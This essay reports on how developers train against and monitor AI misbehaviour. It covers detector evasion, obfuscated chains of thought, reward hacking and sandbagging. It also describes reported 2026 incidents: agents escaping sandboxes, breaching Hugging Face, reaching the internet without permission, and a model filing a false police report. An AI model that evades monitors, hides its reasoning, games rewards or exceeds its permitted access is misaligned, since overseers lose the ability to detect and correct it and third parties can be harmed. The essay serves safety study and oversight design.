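In other experiments, training against a detector did produce honest models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes one by the research organisation FAR, in which human labellers preferred deceptive answers unless a lie detector that read the model's activations had exposed them. After RL with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the model lied more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 25% when the detector caught more than about 80%.

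The lying rate also stayed below 25% if the training method kept the model close to an honest starting point. Developers commonly do this with a further term in the reward, called KL regularisation:

R − βm − κD

D measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and κ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. In its simplest form, D is the average of log(p/p₀), where p is the probability the current model gives to its output and p₀ is the probability the starting model would have given it. Suppose the starting model would write a certain disguised hack once in 10,000 attempts, and the current model writes it half the time. The log ratio is log(5,000), or about 8.5. The penalty is κ times that, which is less than a thousandth of a point when κ = 0.0001 but 0.85 points when κ = 0.1, nearly the whole reward in a task worth 1 point. Strong regularisation therefore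 heavily penalises disguises that were rare in the starting model, but it does the same to any other large change, including new skills.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied this trade-off in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), also from FAR. Their models learned to hack coding tasks by returning stored answers, and the researchers penalised them with probes trained to recognise deception in other settings. Some models evaded the probe because their activations shifted, and others justified the hack in their outputs. Hacking and evasion were common at low regularisation, but the models became honest with enough regularisation and a large enough penalty. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, summarise the result as depending jointly on the detector's strength, the regularisation and the pressure training puts on the detector.

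Wong and colleagues used KL regularisation, and their models still evaded both detectors. This seems at odds with the *Atlas*, but the *Atlas* found honesty only at some settings, and Wong and colleagues didn't set out to study the effect of regularisation systematically. When they varied the penalty, small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking at all, because the model learned the hack despite the occasional penalty. Larger penalties suppressed it more often. In the harshest version, where the penalty was doubled and rose in proportion to the detector's score, 40% of the runs broke down and the model gave only wrong answers.

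Dropping attempts flagged by the probe from training, instead of penalising them, entirely prevented the shift in activations, but the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping attempts flagged by the judge made no difference.

Task difficulty also affects hacking. When the researchers replaced some of the hard programming problems with easier ones, only 60% of the runs without a detector ended in hacking, and those runs took about 70 steps longer on average to get there. Hacking adds less reward when the model can often solve the problems legitimately.

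Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to two new tasks. They made the detectors flag more attempts, used easier problems, switched to a stronger judge, and dropped attempts flagged by the probe instead of penalising them. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, both detectors reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task of writing short biographies, where the model could earn more by inventing details, the stronger judge cut these inventions by 86 percentage points and the probe by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the examples it was trained on, but only about 30% of the hacks that appeared in the run. Across all the tasks, no method eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance.

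A second detector can also help if it covers what the first one misses. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic study in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code while avoiding detection. When the model trained against either a detector that read the code or one that read the whole chain of thought, it learned to use its reasoning against that detector. When it trained against both at once, its reasoning no longer helped it insert flaws without alerting the chain-of-thought detector. This is encouraging, but a developer who used both detectors in the reward would need a third for the audit.

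### Nearly identical scores, very different models

In Zhou and Tao's experiment, the detector's final score was almost useless as evidence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short programming tasks with one visible test. The model could pass by returning that test's expected answer, so they counted the hacks using further tests that never influenced training.

One of their detectors was a probe. The other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, since this hack needs no reasoning. The researchers cut the chain of thought short, had the model answer from that point, and checked whether the answer matched its final one. One detector did this at five points and the other at a single early point.

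All three had passed a check on recorded attempts beforehand. Given one hack and one honest attempt, they ranked the hack as more suspicious between 73% and 78% of the time. These are modest figures, so the experiment says less about strong detectors. After training, the results were as follows:

| Detector in the reward | Typical score at the end | Share of attempts that hacked, by run |
|---|---|---|
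| None | not applicable | 98% |
| Probe | almost 0 | 95%, 96%, 97% |
| Early answers, five points | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Early answers, one point | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |

Within each of the last two rows, the runs differed only in their random starting conditions. A developer who looked only at the typical score would have seen zero for both rows, although in some runs the model hacked on about a tenth of its attempts and in others on nearly all of them. In the runs with a lot of hacking, the model had learned to settle on its answer later, but the answer was still the hack. Even the better runs aren't evidence that the detector works, because Zhou and Tao stopped them after 120 steps and don't claim that those models would have stayed as they were.

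The probe failed because the researchers had tested it at the end of the model's code, but the training software read it at a later position in the text, where its score was almost zero from the first step. The model was in effect training without a detector, and this could not be seen from the low score. A developer can guard against both kinds of failure by checking the model's behaviour directly with tests kept out of training, as Zhou and Tao did.

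### Selecting models that pass or training until they pass

A developer can also use a detector to choose between finished models. Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that this differs in kind from training on the detector, and supports this with a small calculation, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* restates.

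Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, one that does what the developer intends. A test classifies both aligned and misaligned models correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of these pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. If the developer discards the models that fail and keeps one of the 18 that pass, it has a 50% chance of being aligned.

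Now suppose the developer trains each model until it passes, and models can easily learn to pass the test without becoming aligned. All 100 models pass, and 10 of them are aligned. A model that passes now has only a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as it would have without the test.

Real developers often do something in between. They audit a model, find a fault, train a bit more to remove it and audit again. Say that each such patch makes a share f of all failing models pass without changing whether they are aligned. Before patching, 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and 1% are aligned and fail. In total 18% pass and 82% fail. So after the patch, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

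(0.09 + 0.01f) / (0.18 + 0.82f)

With f = 0.1, this gives 0.091/0.262, or about 35%. If the developer then patches 10% of the models that still fail, and keeps going, the numbers get worse with every round:

| Rounds of patching | Models that pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 50% |
| 1 | 26% | 35% |
| 2 | 34% | 27% |
| 5 | 52% | 18% |
| 10 | 71% | 14% |

When developers repeatedly audit and patch their models, more and more models pass, which looks like progress, but passing becomes weaker evidence. This happens even if nobody ever puts the test into the reward.

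The calculation assumes that patches never make a model aligned, but some do, because the extra training removes the cause of the fault. For a passing model to still have a 50% chance of being aligned, about 49% of the misaligned models that a patch gets through the test would have to become aligned. We don't know how often this happens in practice, and the patched test can't measure it.

This gives a developer a reason to prefer repairs that fix the cause. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several, such as closing the loophole in the task that rewarded the hack, or identifying which principle the model broke and training it on that principle in general. These seem less likely to teach the model to hide its misbehavior than a penalty for each detected case would. The essay is more favorable to training away reward hacking and careless work than scheming (a model secretly working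 against its developer), and says that a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

### Arguments for training on the detector anyway

Selection works well in MacDermott's example partly because its numbers are favorable. If only 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, which is still a chance of about 2%. A developer in that position needs better training ideas or a much better test.

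Selection also requires several candidates. At a pass rate of 18%, the developer would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passed, and few developers can afford that many large training runs. The candidates may also have more in common than the example assumes. If a single team trains all of them with similar methods, they could all be misaligned for the same reason, and training another the same way wouldn't help.

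A more basic objection is that developers routinely train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, such as human ratings, reward models and written principles. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the experiments on Qwen3-4B, who argues that all alignment training works this way, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a given measure is safe to train on. He sees no basic reason to allow training on a model's outputs but not on its internals.

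In the example, selection gave 50%, so training on the test is the better choice if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than half. That could happen with a test that is hard to satisfy dishonestly, especially early in training, when the model is less able to find a way around it. But the developer couldn't confirm the improvement with the same test, because nearly every model would pass. Bronson Schoen makes this point in reply to Nanda. He considers it essential to have a detector that played no part in training, and he worries that developers will adopt any method that seems to solve reward hacking unless somebody has already shown that it causes obfuscation.

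There is a good case for using some detectors in the training reward and holding out others for the audit. The held-out detectors stay useful only if the model doesn't learn to fool them too.

### How independent a held-out detector is

To see how much this matters, take the same 10% of aligned models and give the developer two tests, each right 90% of the time at first. The developer trains every model until it passes the first test, without changing which models are aligned, and holds out the second. Let p be the chance that a misaligned model now passes the second test. If aligned models still pass 90% of the time, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

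0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9p)

If the training had no effect on the second test, p is still 0.1 and the answer is 50%, as good as selection with a fresh test. If p has risen to 0.3, the answer is 25%. At p = 0.9, the second test is worthless and the answer is back to 10%. A detector kept for the audit must therefore stay out of the reward and also make mistakes that have little in common with those of the detector in the reward.

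Language-model judges don't seem to be very independent of each other. Wong and colleagues took three runs in which the model had trained against one judge, whose accuracy had fallen by 43%. They showed the same attempts to three other judges that had never influenced training, and their accuracy had fallen by 34%, 33% and 30%. A developer who held out one of these three for the audit would have lost most of the benefit of holding it out. Three runs leave a lot of uncertainty (the range for the judge that lost 30% was 12% to 48%), and the researchers say the judges may just have been too weak or poorly instructed.

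A probe and a judge might have less in common, since the probe reads activations and the judge reads text. Developers can also train a new probe after the run. Nanda expects this to work reasonably well if the developer penalised the model with a fixed probe. He is more worried about developers who retrain the probe every hundred steps or so during the run, because the model may then learn activations that no probe can read easily. Retraining is tempting because it would probably make the penalty more effective.

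A detector used in training can become unreliable even when the model behaves well. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of the actual hack from three earlier runs without a detector. When they repeated those runs with the probe in the reward, the model didn't hack and its activations didn't shift. In seven runs with different random settings, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe. A developer who saw the model behaving well might not realise that the probe had become unreliable.

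Before relying on a held-out detector, a developer can test whether it still catches hacks after a model has been trained against a different detector. The developer can train a small model against one detector, identify the remaining hacks by an independent method, and count how many the other detectors still catch. The result may not carry over to a large model, but without any measurement, the developer can't tell whether a detector kept out of training still works.

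### Hiding the chain of thought from graders

Developers have tried harder to protect the chain of thought than any other held-out evidence. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading it directly in RL. The models that score attempts are supposed to receive only the answers and actions, but they have received the chain of thought by accident.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found accidental grading of chains of thought in the training of models the company had already released. OpenAI says this affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models, but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear sign that the chains of thought had become less useful for oversight, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy.

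OpenAI showed a draft to an outside group, Redwood Research, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence were that access to the chain of thought made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that a general measure of how well the chain of thought reveals behaviour stayed about the same during the affected training. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

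The remaining concern is rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only then. Over a very long run, the model could learn to leave such statements out, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would change. Redwood Research puts the chance that training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. It also points out that the model's reasoning might still reveal a harmful action. But the suppression would remove early evidence that the model had such a goal.

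Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' chain of thought to the reward more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error did this in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected a much smaller number of episodes for Opus 4.6. Redwood Research suspects that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

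One way to check whether the grader has access to the model's reasoning is to alter only the chain of thought in recorded attempts and score them again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader has access.

A developer that avoids this mistake still can't assume that the chain of thought is reliable. Drori and colleagues found that penalties on the output can change the reasoning too, and Zhou and Tao cite work in which obfuscation learned this way carried over to tasks outside the training set. Developers also fine-tune new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on misleading habits of reasoning. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that both effects influenced OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did.

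## Monitoring and stopping a training run

A developer can use a detector during training without including it in the reward, by having it raise alerts that staff act on. On 29 October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described such a system. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, it covers every RL run and every evaluation involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most work with models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

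### From a probe to a person on call

The system monitors agents, which are models that work through a task by using tools such as a command line. Cheap tools screen a large amount of activity, and expensive ones examine the few cases that remain. NDTV Profit and Diario TI (2026) describe the steps as follows:

1. Activation probes read the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a concern. OpenAI sets them to miss as little as possible, which means many false alarms.
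2. A second language model, the reviewer, reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
3. An investigating agent takes up the cases that the reviewer flags. It can read the agent's whole history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, including RL runs, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents.
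5. If the case still looks serious, a person receives an alert. High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes.

OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that somebody may have to stop, such as an agent breaking out of its isolated environment. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

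The company does not apply the probes to frontier RL runs, which train the most capable models, or to its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Without this first step, the reviewer has far more to read, but no case can get lost before review.

In these runs, the reviewer checks the agent's work when the agent ends its turn and whenever it condenses its earlier work to free space in its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once). An agent can therefore work for a long time between reviews. OpenAI says it is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

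OpenAI is still studying whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the work that the probes check but don't flag. A sample like this is better at finding common problems than rare ones. If the probes missed 100 similar episodes, the chance that the sample would include at least one is over 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), but if they missed only one, the chance would be 5%.

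### Why the system needs several layers

When misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every million training episodes are bad, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. A detector has 95% recall, meaning that it flags 95% of the bad episodes, and it also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average it flags 9.5 bad episodes and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged episodes that are really bad, is

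9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Staff would have to read more than 100 transcripts to find one real case. Now add a second layer that keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, and then a third with the same rates:

| Layers | Bad episodes flagged | Harmless episodes flagged | Precision | Bad episodes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 95% |
| 2 | 8.55 | 10 | 46% | 85.5% |
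| 3 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 99% | 77% |

A single detector with 95% recall would reach 46% precision only if it flagged no more than about one harmless episode in 90,000. Layers also save computing, because the second layer checks about 1,010 episodes instead of a million. It can therefore use nearly 1,000 times as much computing on each episode for the same total.

However, every layer also discards some real cases, and with three layers the system catches fewer than eight of the ten bad episodes. The figures also assume that the second layer's mistakes are independent of the first layer's, but if one detector flags a harmless episode, the next will probably flag it too. If the second layer kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, precision would be only about 8%.

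Detectors can also miss the same problems, especially if they all read the model's own account of what it is doing. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports an example that METR found at Anthropic. In an incident involving Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't. The model's justification for its actions seems to have misled the monitor. This is a good reason to compare transcripts with network logs, which record what the agent did but not its explanation.

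False alarms also determine when OpenAI is willing to alert people. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. For other work, OpenAI sends alerts only during office hours, and it has switched them off for internal Codex use.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. But it gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't work out the monitors' real precision or how many cases they miss.

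### Alerts that leave the reward unchanged

When a monitor flags a training episode, OpenAI keeps the episode in training and doesn't change its reward. It wants to avoid repeating the result of an earlier experiment, in which a model penalized for its chain of thought kept hacking but stopped revealing it. The monitors run asynchronously, so training continues while they check episodes.

The model therefore keeps learning from the flagged episode, and staff have to correct the cause separately. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, as The Indian Express reports them, recommend cleaning up the training tasks and adjusting the graders so that a model loses reward for exploiting its environment.

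OpenAI also tracks how often the flags occur during training, and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Like repeated patching after an audit, this reintroduces a little of the pressure that OpenAI is trying to avoid. The pressure is probably much weaker than that from a penalty, because staff make only a few such decisions during a run.

A model may become harder to monitor even without this pressure. OpenAI says advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company therefore measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

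### The escapes of July and September 2026

Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier RL runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. But it didn't run these monitors on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

The agents in these evaluations were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, shared what they found, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to succeed at their assigned tasks. They later gained access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A security alert on 19 July led to the activity being discovered by staff, who connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

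OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to intervene.

According to Diario TI, no outsider has published a validation of the replay. The replay was also an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had used hindsight during its investigation to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour involved. Success on the same incident is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. METR (2026) independently investigated the agents' behaviour, mostly for the period from 7 to 13 July, but did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies.

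The replay also can't show what people would have done with the alert. In late May, during training, an internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

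OpenAI also found evidence in the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the incident. As training went on, the model had tried more often to search for hidden files, inspect system settings and test the limits of tools, and training had reinforced this behaviour. Severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. Someone following these trends during the run might have had a reason to stop it weeks before the breach, although OpenAI found them later, when it had newer monitors and knew what to look for.

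A second escape, in September, tested the monitors during a live training run. A model found a gap in its network restrictions and reached an external chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises OpenAI's post of 18 November, dates the escape to 20 September. This fits The Tribune's report that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause.

This time the monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person started to review it three minutes later. This is better evidence for the system than the replay, because the monitors had to detect the behaviour as it happened. But it is a single case reported by OpenAI, and it doesn't show whether the monitors missed other escapes.

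Stopping the run took much longer. It should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it at all, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Under a rule OpenAI had introduced in August, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The September run seems to have continued for about five times that long.

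### Cutting off the model's output

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that stops research jobs by cutting off their access to inference engines, the software that runs a model to produce its output. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each new job receives an identification number from Control Room and includes it in every request for output. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once a researcher or a monitor orders a stop, the engines refuse the job's requests.

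An RL run needs a constant supply of new attempts from the model, so it can't make much progress once the model's output stops. The job's code may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it gets nothing more from the model. If the model has already changed something on another computer, staff have to deal with that separately.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because research teams write their own job code and change it often. A stop command inside that code could fail if one team made a mistake. The engines run far fewer versions of code, and OpenAI manages them centrally. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engines refuse all requests, so work stops instead of continuing unchecked.

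OpenAI says the model's output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. The delay occurs because the system temporarily stores permissions to handle the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. But the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. In the September case, the run was stopped after about 2 hours and 45 minutes. If an alert had come after 15 minutes and staff had taken another 30 minutes to decide, the run would have stopped after about 46 minutes. If the monitor had ordered the stop itself, the run could have ended in under 16 minutes.

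Automatic stops would therefore save more time than reducing the 35 seconds to zero. They would also make false alarms more disruptive. In the invented example with two layers, a run of a million episodes produces about ten false alarms. If every alarm stopped the run, there would be about ten needless stops. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI can let the monitor order a stop according to the severity of the case. This limits the disruption but requires the monitor to judge severity correctly.

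OpenAI hasn't released independent tests of Control Room or figures on how often it has stopped jobs and how often it did so by mistake. METR has agreed to assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Requiring evidence before training continues

A stop control needs someone to notice a problem, whereas a gate stops the run unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. Checkpoint tests are the simplest way to produce that evidence, but they work much better for common faults than for rare ones. To be 95% confident that a coding model hacks on fewer than 1% of attempts, a developer needs about 300 test attempts without a hack, since a model that hacked 1% of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing. To rule out a rate of 10 in a million with the same confidence, the developer would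 need about 300,000 clean attempts. If the model recognises the test and behaves differently, the result may be misleading however many attempts there are.

OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this last problem. They recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds that block further progress. They also recommend doing a safety analysis and then using checkpoints to attack the training environment, so that staff can find and close gaps before a stronger version of the model encounters them.

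Evidence can also come from other runs. During the August hold on its largest RL run, OpenAI trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale to learn how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This is safer than starting the large run to see what happens, but the large run may produce abilities or habits that the smaller ones didn't.

A safety case would use such evidence in a structured argument that a run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI aspires to documentation as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power, but says that new abilities make this standard hard to meet.

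The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A simple safety case for our coding model might argue that the model is unlikely to attack other computers, that it would probably fail to leave its isolated environment if it tried, and that staff would probably stop it in time if it succeeded. Suppose that the chance of an attempt during the run is 10%, the chance that an attempt leads to an escape is 10%, and the chance that staff fail to stop an escaped model in time is also 10%. The chance of all three is

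0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

This is reassuring only if each estimate takes the earlier failures into account. A model that tries to escape may be unusually capable, and one that escapes may be good at avoiding notice. If the second and third figures are actually 50%, the risk is 2.5%, or 25 times as high. The July incident shows why safeguards shouldn't be treated as independent, because the agents got through the containment in evaluations where the behavioural monitors weren't running.

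By November, according to Raj, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. Approved cases may not all meet the standard that OpenAI had called an aspiration six weeks earlier, and the requirement adds little protection if weak cases are approved.

The September guidelines apply only to RL training. On 18 November, OpenAI described a wider process with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can't move to the next stage without a safety review of the model and its safeguards. The review before internal deployment matters because employees may give a model access to the internet, company messages and code. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's safety committee may oversee them.

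A review between stages can't prevent an incident within the research stage, where the July and September escapes happened. OpenAI now says developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring while it gathers evidence about a model's alignment. It also regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These tests can expose weaknesses, but OpenAI runs them and decides whether the results are good enough.

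### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has disclosed less about how it monitors training. According to Diario TI, the company's risk report of August 2026 describes a separate monitor that checks training data for reward hacking. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against this monitor, which is much the same choice OpenAI made.

Anthropic has weaker models review transcripts of its internal model use afterwards. It checks some of this activity only by random sample, at a rate of 0.2%. The incidents in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations were in this sampled part. At this rate, if an incident is spread over 100 transcripts, the chance that at least one is reviewed is only about 18%. METR found that human review at Anthropic ran days behind. In one case, a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered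 it on 28 September. Reviews this late can help staff correct later training, but they can't stop the action while it is happening.

Google DeepMind has published more about monitoring agents at work than about monitoring training runs. Its June 2026 plan treats an agent as a possible disloyal employee and proposes to measure monitoring by its coverage, ability to detect misbehaviour, and response time. By these measures, OpenAI's July incident was mainly a failure of coverage, while in September detection was fast but the response was slow.

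Google DeepMind also tested a prototype on about a million coding-agent tasks and used it as the basis for a live monitor for its agent Gemini Spark. The company says most flagged events came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal, with no sign of hostile intent. An agent that misunderstands its limits can still do damage, so developers can't dismiss these alerts just because the agent meant no harm.

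## Auditing the finished model

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so auditors can examine one fixed model for as long as the developer is willing to delay its release. They can repeat a test, vary it, or spend a week on one odd answer, which is hard to do while training is still changing the model.

### From the questions to the decision

An audit begins with a list of questions about what the model can do and what it tends to do. A careful developer also decides at the start which results would count as failing. For our coding model, auditors might ask whether it can break into a well-defended server, and how often it returns stored answers instead of repairing a program. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined reward hacking, the ability to sabotage work and many other subjects, and ran the dangerous-capability tests that its own policy requires.

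The developer decides how much the auditors may see. With access only to outputs, they can send prompts and read the answers, as any customer can, though the developer may also show them the hidden chain of thought. With the weights, they can read the model's activations and train copies of it further. With the training data and internal documents, they can look up what the model learned from, which may point them to a fault before they see it in the model's behavior.

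The simplest evidence comes from the model's behaviour. Auditors run the model on fixed sets of tasks and count its failures. People or other models also hold long conversations with it to find problems that the fixed tasks don't test for.

A low score on a capability test can have several causes. The model may lack the ability, the auditors may have prompted it poorly, or the model may be sandbagging, which means concealing what it can do. Auditors therefore try to raise the score with better prompts, better tools or a little fine-tuning on worked examples. Even their best score is only a lower limit on the model's ability, since someone with more time might get a higher one.

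Auditors who have the weights can also inspect the model's internals. Besides probes, they can use sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic tried both on Opus 4.6.

After the audit, someone has to decide whether to release the model. This is hard even if the audit finds no faults, because the auditors may have missed one.

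### Games with planted faults

Researchers test auditors by planting a fault in a model and giving the model to people who don't know what the fault is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then let four teams investigate. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. This suggests that access matters a lot, though with four teams it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

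People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there aren't many expert auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same game many times, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent often fixated on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning, which fits with the failure of the team that had neither. However, the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

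Anthropic built another agent to test models broadly by holding hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged as possibly worrying.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger set of 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and returning stored answers to impossible coding problems. They planted each behaviour in four copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It submitted ten guesses after each investigation and won if any of them was right. Its success depended on the tool it had in addition to ordinary chat:

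| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up varied chats in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes varied first words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
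| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model improved the agent's results because the agent used the raw techniques badly or ignored them. The agent never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools hindered the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

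Tools that read activations gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. In one failure relevant to our coding model, the agent missed that the target was returning stored answers. A sparse autoencoder had found features about the format of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

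The target's training affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations when the target had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less strongly against confessing. The rate was 22.2% when the target had learned from demonstrations and had been trained more strongly against confessing, and in that case no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer doesn't know which of these targets its own model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually over a long training run.

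### Accusing the wrong models

Every model in both of these games had something wrong with it, so the results don't show how often auditors would wrongly flag a sound one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included sound models in a game they ran at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them scored below their ability on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. A blue team of similar size received the weights and had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and training probes. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. After each phase it estimated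 the chance that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What the red team had made | Estimate before fine-tuning | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on a cybersecurity test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

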